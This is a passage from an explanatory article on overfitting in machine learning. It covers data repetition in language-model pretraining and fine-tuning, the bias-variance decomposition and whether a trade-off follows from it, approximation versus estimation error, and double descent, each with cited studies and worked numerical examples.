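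The difference between measures is wider with language models. To make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned an existing model on answers that people had written to sample requests, going through the set 16 times (Ouyang et al., 2022). The validation loss began to rise after one pass, but further passes improved people's ratings of the model's own answers and the scores from a second network that imitated such ratings. The team used those scores to choose the final version. The validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words that one person wrote. A request can have many good answers, so a model may become worse at predicting that person's wording while its own answers improve.

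### One pass through the data

Before fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers have usually had so much text that the model saw each piece about once. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) explains that the training loss is then effectively a test loss. At each step, the model predicts a fresh batch of text, and the program records the loss before updating the weights. The current weights don't depend on that batch, so the recorded loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's risk at that moment.

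In the coin example, such a program would record the 0.32 from before the update, while Yao's training score uses the 0.5 from after it. A model can therefore have a gap in Yao's sense even when its training curve is level with its validation curve. The finished model would probably have lower losses on its training texts than on new ones, and it may be able to recite some of the training texts word for word.

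Aitchison concludes that training for one pass should not increase overfitting, as long as the steps are small enough. This rules out overfitting from training too long, since each step reduces the expected loss on new text and not just on a fixed sample. A smaller model or one with different settings might still do better. The argument no longer applies on a second pass, because the weights already depend on the text and the recorded loss becomes a training error in the ordinary sense. Copies of the same article within one web collection presumably have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

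### Several passes over scarce text

Second passes over the same training text are becoming harder to avoid. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that each year web text grows by 3 per cent, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. To imitate a future in which the supply of text limits training, they used only 200 million tokens and repeated them as often as was useful.

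With ordinary settings, the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell over the first passes through the data and then rose. Making models larger also soon stopped helping, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million even with the best number of passes for each. An earlier formula for the value of repeated text could not have predicted the rise in loss, because in that formula more passes never increase the loss. Kim and colleagues point out that its developers had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting it.

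They then tuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The customary value is 0.1. The best value turned out to be 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. Loss now fell steadily with size, following the curve

validation loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. It rests on only four model sizes, so the limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is a long extrapolation.

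Under ordinary settings, the largest model fits Gelman's description of overfitting, since a simpler model trained on the same text beats it. With the new settings, a model of the same size beats all the smaller ones, so having too many parameters for the data was not by itself the problem. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes along with the weight decay, so their comparison doesn't show how much the weight decay alone would have helped.

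Batch size and the way documents are cut into sequences also affect how often data can be repeated without harm. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches work better when data are repeated, probably because they make the updates noisier. It also recommends cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, so that no sequence is repeated exactly. This lowers the loss and makes more passes worthwhile.

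Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked words. Each pass over the text hides different words, which gives the models some protection from overfitting. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), validation loss still eventually rose at every model size and amount of text, though it rose later when there was more text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained diffusion models with the strong weight decay that suited ordinary language models. Their validation loss fell substantially, and the two kinds of model then performed about equally well.

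Kim and colleagues also found that overfitted models can work better in combination than models tuned to perform best individually. They trained several models of 300 million parameters separately and combined their predictions. With the settings that were best for a single model, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew. With more passes over the training data and less weight decay, the estimated limit fell to 3.27, although each model was more overfitted. They suggest that such models pick up different features of the text, which the combination can use.

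### Repetition in fine-tuning

All these pretraining results measure success by validation loss. In fine-tuning, repetition can raise that loss and still improve what the developers care about. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions that other models had written. Every run in the table below had 51,200 updates, each on one solution, so a run with more passes through its data used fewer distinct solutions. The scores are average percentages of correct answers on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

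| Passes | Distinct solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

After 32 passes, each model's top prediction for the next token was correct almost every time in a sample of its training solutions. Olmo3-7B's training loss approached zero and its loss on 1,000 held-out solutions rose substantially, yet its score more than doubled. Kopiczko and colleagues had also chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, which should, if anything, have favoured single-pass training.

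Much of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. After one pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24 per cent of them, and after 32 passes it finished about 89 per cent. Unfinished answers score nothing, and the share of finished answers grew by a larger factor than the score did. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues tentatively suggest that the fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already had, which fits both findings, but they leave the full explanation as an open problem.

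Extra data can still help. In a separate test with solutions from a strong model, Olmo3-7B scored 26.1 per cent after 16 passes through 400 solutions and 35.5 per cent after 16 passes through 1,600. Repetition helps only up to a point. Qwen3-4B did best with eight passes and lost more than half of its score by 128, though it's unclear whether the extra passes or the shrinking set of solutions caused the drop. Judged by its answers, this model can overfit too, but the decline starts later than a rising validation loss would suggest.

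### Damage that appears later

Held-out accuracy can also miss a cost of repetition altogether. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, took a model that could already solve about 95 per cent of a set of competition problems and trained it on its own correct solutions to other problems. One version saw 579 solutions about eight times each. Another saw 4,480 solutions once. A third went through the same 579 problems as often as the repeated version, but with a new solution each time. Sheikh then trained all three further on material that didn't teach mathematics and tested them again:

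| Version | Before further training | After a pass over everyday instructions | After a short, harsh course of instructions | After a short, harsh course of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Solutions seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The harsh courses of further training lasted only 20 updates, at three times the usual learning rate. The version with new solutions was unharmed, so the weakness must come from repeating the texts and not from having few problems. Before the further training, an engineer comparing the three versions on new problems would have had no reason to call any of them overfitted.

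The effect went in the same direction in every repetition of the mathematics experiment, but its size ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points in the harsh course of instructions. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The loss also depended on how the later training was done. Sheikh had trained a small set of added weights, known as an adapter, and the losses in the table occurred when the later training continued with the same adapter. When Sheikh merged it into the main model and started a new one, the pass over everyday instructions did no harm, contrary to the prediction Sheikh had registered in advance. The harsh course of instructions still lowered the repeated version's accuracy by 9.4 points more than that of the version trained on each solution once, though Sheikh tried this only once.

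These models were trained on something they could already do. Sheikh also tried teaching a model an artificial skill it lacked. In that case, repetition mainly made the skill harder to learn, and the version with new solutions lost the most in later training.

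## Does lower bias have to cost higher variance?

Many textbooks explain overfitting by splitting a model's prediction error into bias and variance. In the usual account, a more complex model has less bias and more variance, and it overfits when the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias. The split always holds for squared error, but more complex models do not always have less bias and more variance.

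### Splitting the error

Take one input x, where outcomes have a true mean m. A method fitted to some training set predicts f at x. A different training set would give a different f, and f̄ is the average over all training sets of the same size. If y is a new outcome at x, the miss can be written as a sum:

y − f = (y − m) + (m − f̄) + (f̄ − f).

Here y − m is the noise in the new outcome, m − f̄ is the same for every training set, and f̄ − f is how far this particular fit departs from the average fit. Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the noise and the departure from the average fit each average to zero and are independent of each other. This leaves

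expected squared error = noise variance + (f̄ − m)² + variance of f.

The middle term is the squared bias. Averaging over inputs gives the expected risk. The derivation uses no property of the fitting method, so the result is an identity that holds for both a flat line and a neural network.

In the coin example, with five points around y = 2x, the terms are easy to calculate. These figures are averages over all the ways the coins can fall, for new inputs anywhere between 0 and 4:

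| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 5.33 | 0.20 | 6.53 |
| Straight line | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 2.07 |

Moving from the flat line to the straight line adds 0.13 of variance but removes 5.33 of squared bias, so expected squared error falls by 5.20. The two larger models add more variance without reducing bias, because the straight line already has none.

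Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, describe a similar identity for log loss that uses a different kind of average prediction. A classifier's error rate doesn't split as cleanly into bias and variance. If a classifier gets a certain case wrong with most training sets, a training set that changes its answer can only help, so variance on that case lowers the error rate.

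### The trade-off is a further claim

The trade-off is the claim that bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more complex. The identity would imply this if the expected error stayed the same. *The Bias-Complexity Tradeoff*, a teaching page from Towson University, argues that anyone who increases one term must reduce the other to keep the expected error constant. That is correct, but people usually change a model to change its error. In the table, the total drops from 6.53 to 1.33 in a single step.

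*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought the decomposition to the attention of machine-learning researchers and contains the best-known statement of the trade-off: "The price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They argued that a machine flexible enough to learn almost any rule also responds to chance features of its training data, so it needs a very large training set. A machine designed for one task is harder to build but easier to train.

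The paper illustrates the two extremes with 100 noisy observations of a curve at evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1. A prediction chosen without looking at the data has no variance, but probably a large bias. A curve drawn through every point has no bias at the recorded inputs, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. A moderately smooth curve does better than either. Elsewhere, the paper makes the milder claim that there is "often" a trade-off.

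Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the idea of a tradeoff to the statistician Ulf Grenander, who in the early 1950s compared it to an uncertainty principle. The textbooks Neal quotes say that variance "tends to" increase with complexity. The diagram that usually accompanies the claim leaves out that qualification and shows test error as a U, which falls while bias is dropping faster than variance is rising, and then climbs.

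Neal accepts that the trade-off is real in several families of models, including smoothing splines, kernel regression, polynomials and decision trees of increasing size. In least squares, the variance at the training inputs is the absorbed noise, ps²/n, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters, p, as long as the data can determine them all.

Theoretical bounds are weaker support. In many of them, the upper limit on a model's error rises with the model's complexity, but a higher limit doesn't mean the error itself is higher.

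Bias and variance can trade off without producing a U-shaped test-error curve. Boosting builds a predictor from many small corrections, and Neal cites a proof by Bühlmann and Yu that under certain conditions each further round adds less variance than the one before. Test error can then keep falling even as bias falls and variance rises. Refuting the trade-off therefore requires measuring bias and variance separately.

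### Measuring both terms in neural networks

Geman and colleagues measured bias and variance, and wrote that for neural networks "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", the units between a network's inputs and its outputs. Neal points out that their own results don't fit this well. In their experiment on handwritten digits, variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of network sizes. Geman and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to incomplete convergence and to stopping training early.

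Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with modern equipment. They tested networks with one hidden layer, at many widths, on three image datasets and a simple curve. For each width, they trained a network on each of 50 resampled versions of the training set, usually continuing long after it classified every training image correctly. They didn't use weight decay or other methods of constraining a network. They measured variance by the spread of the 50 predictions and bias by the error of their average.

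Bias and variance both fell as the networks became wider. This also happened when the training set was cut to 100 digit images, where one would expect variance to cause the most trouble, though the size of the training steps then had to be tuned for each width. When every network used the same step size, bias no longer fell steadily. Resampling one data set only approximates collecting new ones, but it's hard to see why that would reverse the trend.

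A network's predictions also depend on the random weights it starts from. Neal and colleagues therefore split the variance again:

total variance = average variance between starting points + variance between training sets after averaging over starting points.

For two of the image collections, the experiment used 100 networks of each width, trained from 10 starting points on each of 10 training sets. As the networks widened, the variance due to starting points shrank, which lowered the total variance. The variance due to training sets rose slowly and then levelled off.

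Averaging many networks with different starting points would remove nearly all of the part of the variance that shrinks as networks widen. It would leave the bias unchanged, so widening the networks would lower the bias and, for a while, slightly raise the variance. The result therefore doesn't rule out a mild trade-off for such averages, though the variance wouldn't climb steadily as it does in the textbook diagram. Neal and colleagues also found that variance behaved differently when they made networks deeper instead of wider. Some of their curves have an early hump in variance, which is related to the second fall in test error known as double descent.

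*On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that squared bias and variance are about equal on each case that an ensemble of deep networks classifies correctly. This pattern and the trade-off could both hold, because the paper compares different cases under one ensemble, while the trade-off compares models of different complexity.

### When averaging lowers both

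Curth found an exception to the rule that doesn't involve neural networks. It occurs in nearest-neighbour averaging, which predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar training cases. The most complex version, with k = 1, is the nearest-neighbour rule that Efron and Tibshirani tested. As k grows, the predictions become smoother until they all equal the overall average.

Curth simulated 100 training points with five inputs each and outputs that followed a curved rule plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. Each prediction averages the k nearest neighbours, so the noise contributes a variance of 25/k, which falls from 25 with one neighbour to 2.5 with ten. At the training inputs, bias behaves as textbooks describe. It is zero with one neighbour and grows as more distant points enter the average. At new inputs, bias first fell as k increased and only later rose. For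 values of k up to about ten, adding neighbours lowered both bias and variance.

This happens because a new input has no exact match in the training data. Curth divides the bias into two parts. Mismatch bias arises because the neighbours' average input differs from the new input. Averaging bias arises because, when the underlying rule is curved, the average of several outcomes differs from the outcome at the average input.

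Suppose that the rule in the coin example is y = x² instead of 2x, and that the recorded inputs are again 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. At the new input x = 1.4 the true mean is 1.96, and the method gives these results:

| Neighbours | Average prediction | Mismatch bias | Averaging bias | Squared total bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
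| 3 | 1.67 | −0.96 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 2.37 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 16.32 | 0.20 |

With one neighbour, the estimate uses only the point at x = 1, which is too far to the left. Adding the point at x = 2 balances it and reduces both bias and variance. With three neighbours, the two kinds of bias happen to cancel. Beyond three, the usual trade-off holds, and more neighbours mean less variance but far more bias.

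The input 1.4 is a favourable example for this argument. At 1.1, which is close to a recorded input, a second neighbour would add bias. But across all new inputs between 0 and 4, adding a second neighbour halves the average variance and leaves the average squared bias unchanged at 1.78.

With more inputs the effect is stronger, because the points are further apart. In Curth's simulation, the nearest of the 100 training points is on average more than a quarter of the input range away from a new one, and nearly all the bias was mismatch rather than averaging bias. Geman and colleagues' illustration has one input and 100 evenly spaced points, so no new input is more than a hundredth of the range from a recorded one. The difference between old and new inputs barely matters in that example, which may be one reason it was easy to overlook.

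### Is overfitting the same as high variance?

Course material often treats high variance and overfitting as the same thing. On the Towson page, which calls the variance term "Complexity", a high value means overfitting. *The bias-variance tradeoff* (2023), a set of lecture slides, defines overfitting as the extent to which a fit is sensitive to noise in the training data.

Curth also ran the simulation with no noise. One-neighbour prediction then has zero error on the training data and whenever a training input recurs. Its error at new inputs is large, and an intermediate number of neighbours predicts better. The one-neighbour model is therefore badly overfitted by the definitions based on the gap between training and test error or on the existence of a model that predicts better. But it can't be overfitted by the definition in the slides, which requires sensitivity to noise. Measuring the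 outcomes more accurately would not help, because they are already exact, but more training points or a smoother method would.

Curth attributes the whole of this error to bias because Curth keeps the training inputs fixed and lets only the noise vary. Geman and colleagues average over complete training sets, with new inputs each time, so some of what Curth counts as bias can count as variance. Suppose the rule is y = 2x without noise, five training inputs are drawn at random between 0 and 4, and the prediction at x = 2 comes from the nearest one. That neighbour is as likely to be a given distance above 2 as below it, so the average prediction over many training sets is exactly right, and the expected squared error of 0.76 is entirely variance. Brown and Ali, who also redraw the whole training set, found the classical trade-off in regression trees of increasing depth and similar results for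 nearest neighbours. Curth's finding that bias and variance fall together therefore applies to variance from noise in the outcomes, with the inputs held fixed. The finding that some averaging helps even without noise doesn't depend on whether the inputs are fixed, because it concerns the total error.

A cruder method can overfit without variance under either convention. Suppose a lookup table returns the recorded outcome for any input in the training data and 0 for every other input. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 4, a new one will practically never match a recorded one, so the table predicts 0 for new cases whatever its training set, and those predictions have no variance. If the rule is y = 2x with no noise, the table's training error is zero and its risk is 21.3, all of it squared bias. Few people would hesitate to call this model overfitted, since it has memorised its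 data and learned nothing else.

A model can also have high variance without overfitting, at least for people who think of overfitting as avoidable. The straight line in the first table has a variance of 0.33, which rises with the noise, but it is the correct model, and no simpler model in the table predicts better.

### Approximation and estimation

A second pair of terms, approximation error and estimation error, adds to the confusion. Suppose a method chooses its model from a fixed class, such as all flat lines. The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class minus the Bayes error. The estimation error is the risk of the fitted model minus the risk of the best model in the class. In the coin example, the best flat line is y = 4, with a risk of 6.33, so the approximation error is 5.33. The fitted line y = 3.8 has a risk of 6.37, so its estimation error is 0.04. Over all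 the ways the coins can fall, the estimation error averages 0.20.

These numbers equal the squared bias and variance of the flat line, but the terms are not interchangeable. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, says that statisticians call the estimation error the variance and the approximation error the bias. It also labels the region of large estimation error "overfitting". The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) labels the approximation and estimation parts "Bias" and "Variance", in quotation marks.

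Brown and Ali show that the two splits agree for ordinary least squares but not in general. Their relation is

bias = approximation error + estimation bias,

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance.

When the loss is squared error, bias here means squared bias. Estimation bias is the risk of the average prediction minus the risk of the best model in the class. Estimation variance is the expected risk of the model that best fits the training data minus the risk of the average prediction. Optimisation error arises when a method fails to find that best-fitting model.

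Estimation bias can be negative, because an average of models doesn't have to belong to the class they came from. Brown and Ali use the example of a stump, a rule with a single step. One training set might give a stump that predicts 6.1 below x = 1.6 and 9 above it, and another might give one that predicts 7 below x = 2.1 and 9.8 above it. Their average has two steps, with values 6.55, 8 and 9.4, so no single stump can reproduce it. If the true rule rises gradually, the average may predict better than the best stump.

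Bias is therefore a poor guide to what a class of models can represent. When Brown and Ali grew regression trees on simulated data, the bias dropped to about zero beyond a depth of six. Even the best tree of that depth could not match the true rule, so the approximation error was still above zero, but a negative estimation bias offset it.

A trade-off is unavoidable in one case. No model in the class beats the best one, so the estimation error can't be negative on average, and its two parts, estimation bias and estimation variance, must add up to at least zero. If estimation bias lowers the total bias by 0.3, estimation variance must be at least 0.3. This sets a minimum variance for classes whose averages fall outside them, but it doesn't imply that variance must rise whenever the class gets larger.

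### Recht's objection and what survives it

Ben Recht, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the trade-off more bluntly. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), Recht writes that the decomposition is always true for squared loss but that "there's nothing that prevents both terms from being zero". In the coin example, somebody who predicted 2x without looking at the data would have neither bias nor variance, though only through luck or prior knowledge. Recht adds that one can build models with any combination of bias and variance, and that the pattern depends on how one defines the models and their complexity. Recht also thinks belief in the trade-off does harm by discouraging people from using large models.

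In *overfitting to theories of overfitting*, a discussion on the site Tildes, readers of the post replied that nobody needs to treat the trade-off as a hard rule. One, a computer science student, defended it as a useful generalization for beginners, many of whom think for a time that a closer fit is always better. Another argued that complexity can be measured once the problem is specified. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of slides from LMU Munich with the same title as the 2024 textbook, likewise states only that models with low bias "usually" have higher variance.

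For some families the rule is exact. Take Gelman's single observation y again, with an unknown mean μ and a noise variance of 1, and let the estimate of μ be cy, where c is a setting between 0 and 1. Then

squared bias = (1 − c)²μ² and variance = c².

Raising c raises the variance and, unless μ is zero, lowers the bias. If μ is 1, the sum of the two is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 at c = 0.5, so it follows the textbook U-shaped curve.

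A similar pattern appears when physicists and statisticians estimate the shape of a distribution by placing a small bump over each data point and adding the bumps up. Shyamsundar (2025), in *The bias–variance–correlation tradeoff and its implications for ML applications in HEP*, draws ten such estimates from samples of 1,000 points, once with narrow bumps and once with wide ones. Wider bumps reduce variance but increase bias.

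This supports the milder claim that the trade-off is a useful regularity within a fixed family of models. But it fails for networks of increasing width and can fail for nearest-neighbour rules with different values of k, and both of these are fixed families. In the examples where the trade-off holds, the setting controls how strongly the data influence the prediction and changes little else. Widening a network also changes how much its result depends on the starting weights, and adding a neighbour also changes how well the neighbours surround the new input. An engineer who suspects that a large model has too much variance can't confirm this by counting its parameters, but can retrain it on resampled data and see how much the predictions change.

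## Does double descent contradict the classical account?

In double descent, test error follows the textbook U as a model grows, reaches a peak and then falls again. The second fall begins near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Some models far beyond that size predict better than any smaller one. Double descent may contradict the U-shaped diagram, but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it does not contradict the split of error into noise, squared bias and variance.

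### The curve and its earlier sightings

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named the double descent curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their clearest example uses 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model is a weighted sum of N randomly chosen wave functions of the pixels, and training adjusts only the weights. Beyond N = 10,000, infinitely many sets of weights fit the images exactly, and they chose the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. As N grew, test error traced a U that rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify digits at all, and then fell below the bottom of the U. Test error was lowest in the limit of infinitely many functions.

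A small neural network gave a similar curve on 4,000 images of digits. It has ten outputs for each image, so an exact fit must match 40,000 numbers, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. By the same calculation, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. Many networks for ImageNet are smaller than that, and Belkin and colleagues thought the ordinary U-shaped curve was a better guide to them.

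Belkin and colleagues also suggested why so few people had noticed the curve. Statisticians usually worked with a few fixed inputs or smoothed their fits, and people who train networks tend to stop when test error stops improving. The peak is also narrow enough to miss if one tries only a few model sizes. A forum post, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, credits Belkin and colleagues with discovering the phenomenon, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues. The new claim Belkin and colleagues made in 2019 was that the curve is general.

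### Larger networks, longer training and more data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, tested that claim on modern networks. In one experiment they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at many widths on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They gave 15 per cent of the photographs a wrong label and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the point where training error approached zero, and fell again.

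Wrong labels made the peak higher, but some networks had a peak without them:

| Data and network | Wrong labels added | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10 or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10 or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, Transformer | none | yes | no |

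A simpler five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels had a peak under one training algorithm and none under another. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found a peak for such a network without added noise, and suggests that existing mistakes in the CIFAR-10 labels may be responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that randomness is essential. They would expect the same curve if a hidden formula that the network couldn't represent determined every wrong label, because the network would have just as much trouble fitting the labels even though they contained no true noise.

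The last column of the table concerns a single network as it trains. When some labels are wrong, the test error of a large network first falls, then rises as the network comes close to fitting all the training data, and then falls again. For a medium-sized network that can only just fit the data, test error follows the familiar U-shaped curve, so early stopping helps.

More data can make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English with 4,000 and with 18,000 training samples. The larger set usually gave better results, but fitting it takes a larger model, so the peak in test error occurs at a larger model size. Some models that were well past the peak with 4,000 samples were close to it with 18,000, and they translated worse.

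Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of cases on which it reaches an average training error of about zero. They use this quantity to describe the effects of model size, training time and amount of data together. They conjecture that more complexity can raise test error only where this number is close to the number of training cases, and that elsewhere it always lowers test error. The conjecture is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how close the two numbers must be. "About zero" is also loose, since they chose their threshold of 0.1 by rule of thumb. Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak in test error, though one survived in ResNets on CIFAR-100 with correct labels.

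### Why the error peaks at the threshold

Linear regression shows how an exact fit can improve as it gains parameters. Suppose the rule is again y = 2x, with the coin that adds or subtracts 1, but the inputs now come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The observer has one observation, at x = 0.1, and the coin adds 1, so y is 1.2. A line through the origin that fits this point has a slope of 12 instead of 2. With an input so close to 0, only a large slope could fit the noise, and most new inputs are much farther from 0. On average, the wrong slope adds 100 to the squared error of a new prediction.

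If we add a second input that is unrelated to y but happened to equal 1 in that observation, many pairs of coefficients fit the point exactly. The minimum-norm pair is 0.12 and 1.19. The second input absorbs most of the noise with a modest coefficient, and the added error drops from 100 to 4.95. The model has twice as many parameters but a less extreme fit. It has also lost nearly all of the real slope, which causes most of the remaining error.

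With more observations, the problem arises when the number of inputs, p, is close to the number of observations, n. Some combination of inputs then barely varies in the training data, and the fit gives it a very large coefficient to match the noise. When p = n, there is only one exact fit, and least squares must use it even if its coefficients are very large. With fewer inputs, least squares can leave some of the noise unexplained, while with more inputs there are many exact fits, and the minimum-norm rule selects one with small coefficients.

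*Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), a post by one of Nakkiran's co-authors, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely. The post concludes that "sometimes overfitting is not that bad", which makes sense only if overfitting means an exact fit to the training data rather than a harmful one.

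Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact average error for independent Gaussian inputs. If the noise variance is 1 and the model includes every input that matters, the new-inputs error below the threshold is

1 + p/(n − p − 1),

and for the minimum-norm solution above the threshold it is

1 + S(1 − n/p) + n/(p − n − 1),

where S is the sum of the squared true coefficients. In the second formula, the middle term is the squared bias and the last is the variance. When p is within one of n, the average is infinite, though any single data set gives a finite error.

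The table uses n = 100 and S = 5. Only the first ten inputs affect the outcome, and the rest are useless.

| Inputs, p | Squared bias | Variance | New-inputs error | Same-inputs error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.50 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 1.90 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 11.11 | 12.57 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 4.51 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 5.61 | 2.00 |

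Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain why the variance and bias columns move in opposite directions above the threshold. The variance falls because a fit with more inputs can match the same outcomes with smaller coefficients. The bias grows because 100 observations span only 100 directions among the p inputs, and the minimum-norm fit leaves out all the others. Gradient descent started from zero converges to this fit, so an analyst can get it without choosing it.

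In this example the error does fall a second time, but the large models still predict poorly. The ten-input regression predicts far better than any of them, and beyond 200 inputs the error rises again towards 6, the error of predicting zero for every case.

A large model can predict better than smaller ones when useful inputs are many and weak. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 40 observations and 100 inputs, with S = 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and add the inputs in random order. Their formula gives an error of 0.67 with all 100 inputs. The best choice below the threshold is to use no inputs, which gives an error of 1.04. Suppose that the effects shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and that somebody who knows this adds the inputs with the largest effects first. Fourteen inputs then give an error of 0.12. Both sequences end with the same 100-input model. Gelman's definition of overfitting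 requires a simpler model that predicts better, so the 100-input model is badly overfitted compared with the models in the informed sequence but not compared with those in the random one.

*Double Descent* (2024), a statistical account of linear models, argues that double descent is "really about under fitting, rather than over fitting", because the later models come closer to the true rule. This explanation fits the example with weak inputs but not the table, where the first ten inputs already contain the whole signal and the error still drops from 12.57 to 4.51.

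The peak can also be avoided. Hastie and colleagues show that when the inputs are independent, ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, has lower error than the exact fit at every ratio of p to n if the penalty is tuned to the data. They also describe a case in which the exact fit is hard to improve on. Each input is a noisy reading of the same few hidden quantities, so every new input adds information about them, and the error can keep falling however many inputs there are.

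### Counting the parameters that a prediction uses

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the horizontal axis of these plots combines two different ways of adding parameters. Belkin and colleagues, for example, used decision trees, which sort cases into groups, called leaves, and predict the average outcome in each leaf. They first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the training digits. Such a tree can't grow any further, so they then averaged more and more full-grown trees. The error peaked exactly where they changed methods. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the error followed a U or levelled off. When they varied only the number of trees, it fell. By changing methods earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

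In linear regression, the change happens automatically. Curth and colleagues prove that minimum-norm regression above the threshold is equivalent to a two-step procedure that first summarises the p inputs in n new variables, without using the outcomes, and then fits n coefficients to those variables. Further inputs improve the summary but don't increase the number of fitted coefficients. By separating the steps, they produced several peaks, and a second descent even in models that never fit their data exactly.

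They then replace the parameter count with a measure of how strongly a prediction depends on individual outcomes. All the methods they study predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, so they define

effective parameters = n × the average sum of squared weights,

where the average runs over whichever inputs one wants predictions for. Averaging k nearest neighbours gives each of them a weight of 1/k, so the result is n/k. For ordinary regression at the training inputs it is p. At new inputs the number stops rising at the point where the way of adding parameters changes, and larger models beyond that point have fewer effective parameters. Plotted against this number, the errors of the trees, boosting and regression fold back into U shapes.

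For the Gaussian example, the effective number of parameters at new inputs is 100 times the variance from outcome noise. It is 11.2 for the regression with ten inputs, 1,111 with 110 inputs, and 11.1 with 1,000. The model with 1,000 coefficients therefore responds to noise about as weakly as the one with ten, which is good evidence that a parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity. But the effective number doesn't determine the error either, because it leaves out the bias. The error is 1.11 with ten inputs and 5.61 with 1,000. The effective number also can't explain why the variance falls, since it is the same variance on another scale. It is still useful for comparing models, because an analyst can compute it without any test outcomes.

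Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. Curth reports that later work extended the measure of effective parameters to deep networks and found that those that fit their training data exactly and still predict well use far fewer effective parameters on new cases than on training cases.

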